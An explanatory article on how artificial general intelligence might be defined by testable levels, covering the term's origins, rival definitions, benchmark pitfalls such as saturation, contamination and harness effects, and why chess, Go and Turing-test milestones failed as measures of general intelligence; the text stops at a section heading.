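# Defining artificial general intelligence by measurable levels: what makes a definition testable and how earlier ones failed

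## What is AGI, and why measure it in levels?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability at roughly the human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess or checking spelling. Researchers have never agreed on what a system must do to count as AGI, and the companies trying to build it each have their own wording. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia both said that AGI was here. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Since 2023 several groups have tried to replace the loose term with graded levels that an observer can check.

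### Origins of the term

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, and Gubrud thought they would probably evolve through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". Gubrud worried that a war machine without people in it could go into action without delay or resistance.

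The name spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former colleague, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001 and says that he did not know of Gubrud's paper.

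The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the term "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implied that every existing program was "weak AI", and because philosophers already used it, following John Searle, for the claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind. "General" also had the appeal of echoing the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Only a minority took up the new name. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that many of them were frustrated with the narrowness of mainstream AI research. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that during the lean years of the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines looked like "a nutcase".

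The 2007 book described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones they did not know about when they were created. Gubrud had written about replacing human brains at work, but the book's description does not compare AGI with humans. Legg's own description does, because it describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

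Companies then adopted the term and changed its meaning again. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares this with two definitions from 2025. Google DeepMind's is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft described the common view as the point where AI can "match human performance at all tasks". A system that matched people at every task but outperformed them at none would meet Google DeepMind's and Suleyman's definitions but not OpenAI's. A system that could do any desk job but could not cook a meal might meet Google DeepMind's but would fail Suleyman's. None of the three specifies whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, a person picked at random or some average of everyone.

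Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the loose definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the organisations that offer them, and they cite Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". The term has also come to describe more capable systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean artificial superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

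### Four families of definition

Most of the definitions in use belong to one of four families.

- Behaving like a human: a machine qualifies if a person who exchanges text with it cannot tell it from another person, as in the "imitation game" that Alan Turing proposed in 1950.
- Matching human mental abilities: a system qualifies if it equals people at faculties such as memory and reasoning, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), take this approach and deliberately leave economic value aside.
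- Learning new things: what counts is how widely or how efficiently a system picks up skills it did not start with, whatever it can already do.
- Doing valuable work: a system qualifies if it can do the jobs people are paid for, which is the idea in OpenAI's charter.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) divides the definitions differently, listing one based on comparison with top human experts and another based on the independent pursuit of complex goals. The first changes whom the system is compared with more than what is measured, so it can be combined with most of the families above. The second is harder to place and could reasonably count as a fifth family.

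A system can qualify as AGI under one family of definitions but not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on mental profile or learning. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive because there was too little evidence that AI was replacing labour. These results carry little weight now, because one person chose and scored the definitions and AI has improved a great deal since the sources appeared. The explanation for the results holds up better. The rival definitions measure different quantities, so better data about a system will not make them converge.

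A more radical complaint is that the "G" is a mistake. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions based on human cognition because human cognition is not general "in any meaningful way". Goertzel had conceded much of this in 2011, when he said that every real system is better at some problems than others and that none will ever be totally general. But some systems are more general than others, which is enough for measurement.

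### Why a single line is awkward

If generality comes in degrees, a definition of AGI with a single threshold has to place it somewhere on the scale. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat intelligence as a continuum, modeled on the Legg–Hutter score. This theoretical measure averages an agent's performance over all tasks a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on the simpler ones. Human level is not a special point on such a scale. The paper uses the score, without trying to calculate it, to argue that AGI needs no exact threshold as long as it sits clearly below superintelligence.

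The human standard also changes over time. People with better schooling and tools can do more, so a machine that matched the people of one decade might fall short of those of the next. Genewein and colleagues deal with this by setting the threshold for AGI at roughly the level of today's median individual.

A further difficulty is that how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can do are independent. Musser shows this with a pocket calculator and the first chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word). The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The chatbots would attempt a poem, a recipe or a legal question, but did most of them badly. For readers who don't consider a calculator AI, a chess program is an equally good example. It makes little sense to ask whether the chess program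 or the early chatbots were closer to AGI without first deciding how to weigh breadth against skill.

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because generality was the property that mattered and the models had it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replied in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that a general system must also perform well. In their view, a model that will try any mathematics problem but is not reliably right is not yet general in a useful sense. Their scheme classes systems only as narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have since criticised this two-way division and proposed five levels of generality.

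AI systems can also be jagged, meaning they are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as performing at expert level on many hard tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. The image goes back at least to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI made management consultants much better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

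Gans, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), stresses that a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and that users have trouble predicting where this will happen. A model can therefore have an excellent average score and still be hard to rely on. The word "jagged" describes this unevenness but doesn't explain it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that, with large models, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task needs or whether the model carries them out.

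Jaggedness is the most serious problem with using a single threshold, because a jagged system passes people at some tasks years before others, so there is no one date when it reaches the human level. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the first system to reach the median human on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman on many of them. Their conclusion largely supports Gubrud's remark about bypassing human equivalence.

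### What a ladder adds, and what it assumes

A capability ladder is an ordered set of levels that an observer can recognise by what a system does. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one that runs from "emerging" to "superhuman". They took the standard levels of driving automation as their precedent, which gave engineers and regulators a common way to talk about cars that partly drive themselves.

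They hoped that defining levels of AGI would bring similar benefits. People can compare two systems that both fall short of AGI if the systems are at different levels. Researchers who disagree about which level deserves the name "AGI" can use the shared vocabulary to agree on where a system stands. Governments and companies can also attach particular risks and precautions to each level and prepare for the next, whereas a single threshold would give them no warning before a system crossed it.

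Measuring AGI in levels assumes that systems can be put in order. Suppose one system does better than 90 percent of people at mathematics but only 10 percent at remembering what it was told last week, while another does better than 50 percent at both. Their averages are equal, but the second system ranks higher if each is judged by its weakest ability, and the first ranks higher if each is judged by its strongest. The scores don't determine which rule to use, so whoever designs the levels has to choose one. Combining the scores can also hide what matters most for safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, which may be a dangerous combination whatever the system's level. Burnell and colleagues report ten separate scores instead of combining them.

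Measuring AGI in levels also requires levels that people can observe. This rules out a level such as "is conscious", since scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. For the same reason, Morris and colleagues define levels by what a system can do, not how it does it. They still called their placement of example systems approximate, because a firm placement would need a standard set of tests that did not exist. According to the AGI Society, there was still no generally accepted test for AGI in September 2026.

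### Benchmarks and how they mislead

In practice, researchers observe and compare AI systems' abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In ARC-AGI-3, for instance, a system explores unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions and has to work out both the goal and the rules. A benchmark score may not accurately reflect the ability it is meant to measure, for several reasons.

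One problem is saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. A successor could improve on that by at most 2.4 percentage points, however much better at mathematics it was. Saturating a test is also not the same as reaching AGI. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, says that a saturated score on its benchmark would not prove AGI.

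Contamination occurs when the data a system learned from includes test questions or close copies of them. If a history exam and its answers are on the web, a model may have been trained on both, and a perfect mark is then weak evidence of how it would do on a fresh exam. Burnell and colleagues recommend private tests for this reason and note that many of the good existing benchmarks are fully public.

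A model's test score can depend as much on the harness as on the model itself. The harness is the software that feeds the model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions during a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. If the pass mark had been 80 percent, for example, the same model would have failed with the standard harness and passed with the adapter.

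Burnell and colleagues think that testers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit that this has an odd consequence, similar to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical dates on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools as the machine.

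## What makes a definition of AGI testable?

A definition of AGI is testable if two people who disagree about a system can follow the same procedure and reach the same verdict. Researchers call this an operational definition: it states what to do and which result counts as a yes. Legg's description of AGI, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, is not yet operational, because it does not say which tasks, which people or how well. Anyone who wants to check it has to settle seven things first:

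- the tasks
- the reference group, meaning the people whose performance sets the standard
- the pass mark
- the aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one verdict
- the test conditions, including tools, harness, time and cost
- the judge
- the procedure for revising any of these later

### Which tasks and which people

If nobody fixes the tasks in advance, a company can pick them after seeing what its system does well. The results then show only that the system is general across tasks the company chose. Aguilera Briones considers this a decisive weakness of the claim that AI is AGI because it beats people at many tasks.

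*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a formal account in which a system can be AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, time and tools. Majumdar argues that without these, the statement "this system is AGI" is undefined rather than false. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI.

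How much that matters depends on what "small" means. Suppose a definition requires success on 90 percent of tasks drawn at random, and a system succeeds on 93 percent. If testers replace one percent of the mix with other tasks, the system still succeeds on at least 92 percent and passes. But if they slightly reword every task, its score could fall much further, because language models can be sensitive to wording.

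The reference group is just as unsettled, and has changed even within Google DeepMind. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose using the whole world population as the reference group. If their scale has a base of 10, one person in ten worldwide can answer a level 1 question, one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question, and so on. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they use a language model to extrapolate from groups who have taken school and reasoning tests. The best versions of this method had low errors when predicting the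 results of whole samples from subgroups. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how accurate the method is for populations that none of the tests reached.

Many benchmarks have no usable human data. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that people often disagree with the answers that benchmark designers marked correct, so a system can lose marks for answering as most people would. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and how long they had. The same details would help a reader judge any claim of human-level performance.

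### One system, five scores

Suppose testers compare a system with skilled adults on five tasks. It scores at the 95th, 92nd, 70th, 55th and 20th percentiles, so it beats 95 percent of skilled adults at its best task and 20 percent at its worst. If human level means the 50th percentile, whether the system reaches it depends on the rule for combining the five scores.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
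| The average percentile is at least 50 | 66.4 | Pass |
| The system beats the median adult on most tasks | 4 of 5 | Pass |
| It beats the median adult on at least 90 percent of tasks | 80 percent | Fail |
| It beats the median adult on every task | 4 of 5 | Fail |

If a test has five tasks, the "90 percent" and "every task" rules are equivalent, because four passes make only 80 percent. The rules can differ on a test with a hundred tasks, where a system that passes 93 meets the "90 percent" rule but not the "every task" rule.

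An average allows strong scores to make up for weak ones. If the system were worse than every skilled adult at the fifth task, it would still pass with an average of 62.4. Requiring an above-median score on every task would be too strict, because most people would fail too. If ability at the five tasks were unrelated, a person with all five skills would have one chance in 32 of passing. The real chance is higher, since people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it is still well below a half.

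Changing the pass mark can also change the result. With a pass mark at the 90th percentile, the system would pass only two tasks and fail under all four rules. Morris and colleagues think a general system should have to pass a very high share of tasks, though probably not all. They give 90 percent as an example but do not set a figure.

Now suppose the testers compare the system with all adults, including those who lack the skill. Assume that everyone without the skill does worse than the system. If a share *s* of adults have the skill, and the system beats a share *q* of those, then it beats this share of all adults:

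(1 − *s*) + *s* × *q*

Suppose the fifth task is repairing computer code, and 10 percent of adults can program. The system beats the 90 percent who cannot program and a fifth of those who can, which puts it at the 92nd percentile of all adults instead of the 20th percentile of adults who can program. If the fifth task is something that 95 percent of adults can do, such as following directions around a building, the system rises only to the 24th percentile. It scores above the median of all adults on the fifth task if fewer than 62.5 percent of them have the skill.

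If exactly half of adults had each of the five skills, the scores would become 97.5, 96, 85, 77.5 and 60. The system would then pass under every rule in the table, though none of its answers had changed.

### Tools, time and cost

GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores differed greatly under two harnesses, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the spread between the six leading models on the standard harness. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between comparable models.

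Results elsewhere are more mixed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on 642 tasks, each with three harnesses, and found that the harness mainly affected the cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per solved task with one harness and 1.3 million with another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number with all three. A strict token budget could therefore change the verdict on Kimi K3 without changing the one on GLM-5.3.

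A definition that doesn't mention time or cost also allows a system to qualify by matching a person's work at a thousand times the price. Speed matters too, since a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute. Burnell and colleagues keep speed out of their list of mental abilities, partly because it depends on hardware and networks, but recommend measuring it for every ability.

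### Judges and revisions

A testable definition needs someone to mark the answers and decide whether a system has passed. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Without an independent auditor, a developer can declare that its own system has passed, which matters most when money or legal duties depend on the result.

Marking is a problem even when nobody has a stake in the result. Many tests use a language model as the marker. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of benchmarks. Whether two benchmarks used a language model as the marker was a better predictor of how similar their rankings were than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

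Testers also need a way to revise the test, because tests become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, cited in Zhu, *One Capability or Many?*, 2026) found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more often so. Without agreed rules for replacing tasks, an enthusiast can drop the ones a system failed and a sceptic can add harder ones whenever it passes. Aguilera Briones recommends numbering each version and applying changes only to future results. Even a well-run revision can prevent direct comparison with earlier scores, as happened with the ARC-AGI puzzles, whose designers openly published and justified a much harder second version.

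### Does the test measure what it should?

A test can have clear rules and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a mathematics exam written in difficult English has low construct validity for people still learning the language, because it partly tests their reading.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the largest survey of the problem, Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, even though authors could meet that standard just by suggesting that their design better reflected what users wanted. These figures are approximate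 because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it draws on this review to argue that many benchmarks are "largely useless". A test may be good even if the paper describing it offers no evidence of its validity, although readers then have no particular reason to trust the test.

Desai and colleagues looked for evidence in models' test scores. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities and the tests measure them properly, a model's rank on one reasoning test should match its rank on another reasoning test more closely than its rank on a knowledge test, but often it did not. In one benchmark meant to measure social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but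 so might one that reasons badly, and model rankings on this benchmark resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests.

One possible explanation is that a single general ability raises scores on all the tests. Desai and colleagues did not correct for this. If so, the tests may be sound but unable to separate abilities that improve together. Either way, a definition that requires separate scores for knowledge and reasoning needs tests that measure them separately.

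Zhu found a similar problem with benchmarks that imitate paid work. Across 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, the four economic ones did not form a distinct group. A three-dimensional summary predicted economic scores slightly better than a single general score did under the best-fitting statistical methods, but worse under another family of methods. The economic benchmarks may therefore add little to a general score. Zhu did not compare any of the scores with results in real workplaces.

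### Would the result repeat?

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under slightly different conditions. It does not guarantee validity. A spelling test could give a system the same score every week and still be a bad test of general intelligence.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. They wanted to know how far a ranking of models would survive a change of tasks or harness. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1:

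reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *R*/(*t* × *h*))

*M* is the variation in scores from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variation from some models doing better on particular tasks, *H* is the variation from some models working better with particular harnesses, and *R* is the remaining variation. The test uses *t* tasks and *h* harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain *t* but does not change *H*/*h*.

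In the data, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Reliability was 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models, but 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular harness. This is a good reason to apply the label "AGI" to a complete system, as Burnell and colleagues also prefer. However, a reliable ranking does not make a pass mark equally reliable. If a new harness adds ten points to every system's score, the ranking stays the same, but some systems that would have failed may now pass.

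Chance can also affect whether a system passes. Suppose the pass mark is 90 percent of tasks and a system passes 42 of 50, or 84 percent. If the 50 tasks are a random sample from a much larger set, the margin of error is about ten points, so the system's true pass rate might be above 90 percent. Testers need to say in advance how they will treat such a result. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

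### Do the tasks resemble real life?

Ecological validity is the degree to which test tasks resemble tasks that people value outside the test. Morris and colleagues make it one of their requirements for a definition of AGI, and they count social and artistic value as well as economic value.

Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a request in plain English into a working database query. About 41 percent used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the speakers in an invented conversation believe. Artificial tasks can be useful for isolating an ability that real work mixes with many others, but results on them may not carry over to real work. For instance, exams that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's high mark on one does not show that it can handle the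 awkward numbers in a real set of accounts.

### Why failure is easier to prove than success

Claims of generality are easier to refute than to prove. If AGI means being able to do every cognitive task that people typically can, then a system that cannot do one of those tasks is not AGI. Passing any finite number of tests doesn't prove that a system is AGI, because it might fail the next one. Morris and colleagues accept this and say that nobody could list every task a sufficiently general system can do.

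Failing a task does not always refute the claim that a system is AGI. If the definition requires only most tasks, one failure is not enough. The system, not a badly designed test, must also be the cause of the failure, and there must be evidence that people can do the task. Nor does a failure show that AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concedes this about benchmark failures, although it argues that no machine will ever be AGI.

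Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, to show that no automatic procedure can correctly determine for every system whether it is AGI, and this includes procedures that a system runs on itself. The theorem says that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, and Majumdar shows that being AGI is a property of this kind. Testers can still gather strong evidence about a particular system, just as engineers test individual programs although no method can check every program for errors.

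Morris and colleagues propose a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding new tasks. If a system passes most of the benchmark, including the new tasks, people can treat it as general for practical purposes. It might still fail some tasks, but they expect the remaining failures to eventually be too specialised or unusual to matter.

If a system passes all 300 tasks drawn at random from a large set, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it would fail fewer than one percent of the tasks in that set. But this holds only for the set they drew from. If the set contains no tasks that require remembering last month's conversations, testers learn nothing about that kind of memory from the 300 passes.

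How testers choose new tasks also affects the result. If they look for failures, the share of tasks the system passes depends partly on how inventive they are. If the developer suggests the tasks, the share will probably be too high. Jagged systems can also fail at things most people find easy, so the assumption that their remaining failures would be unusual is doubtful. A living benchmark is enough for practical purposes only if the testers choose new tasks independently of the developer, by a rule fixed in advance, from a set that covers what ordinary people do.

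### Scoring the definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a way to judge the definitions themselves. The method asks whether a definition could support a public verdict, and rates it low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether it supplies a test that independent people could run
- whether it requires breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance
- whether it states what part autonomy plays
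- whether it specifies the standard or group for comparison
- whether results remain comparable when the test changes

Aguilera Briones deliberately does not add up the ratings, since a total would hide the differences between them.

| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
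| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| François Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The method also includes a position that rejects any single definition of AGI. This position rates low on the first criterion and gets no rating on the others, because it offers no threshold to examine.

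The comparison is least fair to the lowest-rated definition, because Aguilera Briones assembled it from phrases in common use and no particular person proposed it in that form. An advocate could improve its ratings considerably by naming the tasks and the people. Nobody has yet tested whether other raters would agree. The criteria are more useful than the ratings because they show where each definition needs work.

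A separate audit covers who wrote each definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or challenge it, and who can change the rules. It finds that OpenAI has a financial interest both in announcing AGI, which could help it raise money, and in delaying the announcement, which could help it with contracts and regulation. OpenAI's charter names nobody to certify the result. DeepMind employees wrote the DeepMind levels and place their own company's systems on the scale. Hendrycks and colleagues also run the test for their own definition, though the audit finds no documented financial or contractual interest behind it.

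Aguilera Briones does not treat a financial interest as evidence that a definition is wrong, and gives the audit no score. That is sensible, because a financial interest does not determine whether a test is good. The audit is most useful for deciding which results need an outside check. Aguilera Briones also discloses a professional interest in seeing the framework adopted.

### When a better test is a worse definition

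The two highest-rated definitions rely on tests that are easy to specify, one a set of psychological measures and the other a set of unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI's charter concerns work with obvious consequences, but it rates only partial throughout, partly because "most economically valuable work" is very hard to turn into a test. Someone could raise the rating by replacing that phrase with a hundred office tasks that have fixed answers. That would be much easier to check, but passing would be weaker evidence that the system could do a job.

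About 81 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it matches the stored one. This works for arithmetic, but not for tasks like calming an angry customer or deciding which of two research projects to fund. Aguilera Briones notes a similar criticism of Chollet's approach, that it may measure skill at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet's defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap. That supports counting failure as evidence against general intelligence, but it doesn't show that a system that passes has it.

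Morris and colleagues would accept tasks that are harder to score if they are more realistic, including open-ended tasks that people have to assess. Two honest judges may then disagree, and whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the verdict. Aguilera Briones designed the criteria for public verdicts and says other purposes would call for different weights. A safety rule may need a narrow test that triggers early, even if it sometimes raises a false alarm. A contract that ends when AGI arrives needs a verdict both parties will accept, and a forecaster needs a measure that stays comparable from year to year.

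## Why did earlier AI milestones fail as tests of general intelligence?

Long before anyone proposed levels of AGI, researchers treated particular feats as signs of general intelligence. Machines have now achieved many of these feats, but researchers usually haven't concluded that the machines were generally intelligent.

Two faults explain most of these disappointments. A test is too loose if a system can pass it without the ability it is meant to measure, as when a pupil passes a French exam by memorising the answers. A pass then means little. A test is too narrow if it covers only one skill, or if it demands something that general intelligence does not need, such as neat handwriting. Failing a test because of such an unnecessary demand also means little. Many of the best-known milestones were both too loose and too narrow.

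### Chess and Go

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who developed one of the first chess programs in the late 1950s, wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*). In 1957, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Chess Programming Wiki, *Herbert Simon*), but it took forty years.

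Chess seemed a promising test of general intelligence because no computer could examine every possible game. By the Computer History Museum's estimate, a player has about 38 possible moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 84 turns, which gives 38⁸⁴ possible games, a number with 133 digits. The mathematician Claude Shannon noted that a program could use human knowledge of the game to discard most moves quickly. A machine able to beat the best players therefore seemed to need something like human judgement, which might then be useful for other problems. From the mid-1960s, as Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, computer scientists called chess the "drosophila" of AI, meaning that it could teach them about intelligence in general, as the fruit fly had taught biologists about heredity.

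IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, looking several moves ahead and skipping lines of play that could not affect its choice. It scored the positions it reached with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. The argument about 133-digit numbers correctly ruled out searching whole games, but a fast search of the next several moves, with a good scoring formula, was enough to win.

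John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in a book review archived by SWI-Prolog that a computer needed many millions of times as much calculation as a person to play chess at this level. He took this to show how little researchers understood about intelligence. He also thought that the focus on winning tournaments had held back the science, as if geneticists had devoted themselves to racing fruit flies.

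Go was harder for this method because it has many more possible moves and nobody had found a good formula for scoring its positions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned to score them. It trained on human games and on games against itself, and it combined a search with two neural networks, one that suggested promising moves and another that estimated who was winning. This was closer to the judgement that people had once expected of a chess machine, but AlphaGo could not transfer it to anything besides Go. Researchers had to build new systems to apply its techniques to other problems.

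Observers of both matches still credited the programs with human-like thought. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes one commentator who wrote that Deep Blue had won "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly." and a Wired writer who took AlphaGo's most famous move as proof that it "understands". The style of play was weak evidence for this, since a process nothing like human thought can produce moves that look human.

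Chess and Go failed as tests of general intelligence because search and specialised training were enough to win. Each game also tests only one skill, which general intelligence does not require. As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, most people are not good at chess or Go and are no less intelligent for it.

### Turing's imitation game

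Turing (1950) proposed a much broader test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. It is based on a game for three people, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person, and both try to seem human.

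The interrogator in Turing's test can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The imagined respondent pauses for 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Whether or not Turing intended the mistake, it points to a difficulty with the test, since the interrogator would recognize a machine that always answered instantly and correctly.

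Turing knew that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail immediately because he is slow at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in its own way and fail to pass as a man. Turing called this objection "very strong" and replied only that if a machine played the game well anyway, the objection would not matter. He therefore accepted that a thinking machine might fail the test, but not that an unthinking one might pass it.

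He also forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this prediction was separate from the standard for passing. Some later organisers used it as a pass mark anyway.

### Prizes and personas

The Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test, ran from 1991 to 2019. Each year the most convincing program won a bronze medal. A program could win silver by fooling half the judges in the three-player game, and gold in a version that also required a robot body. No program won silver or gold, according to Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) in *A Rigorous Turing Test*.

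The competition had a winner every year, however weak the field, so entrants had a reason to look for tricks. The organisers controlled typing speeds so that judges could not identify programs by their speed. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, had already argued that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful result.

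A similar trick produced the first widely reported pass. In June 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced ten of 30 judges (33 percent) that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers announced the result in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). They had set the pass mark at more than 30 percent, a figure taken from Turing's forecast, so the program would have failed if it had fooled one fewer judge.

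The program's creator, Vladimir Veselov, said that a boy of that age could claim to know anything but would not be expected to know everything. Critics quoted in Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) objected that the character hid the program's odd answers. A judge can easily excuse a strange reply from a child writing in a second language, though the same reply from an adult might suggest a machine.

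### A controlled test of language models

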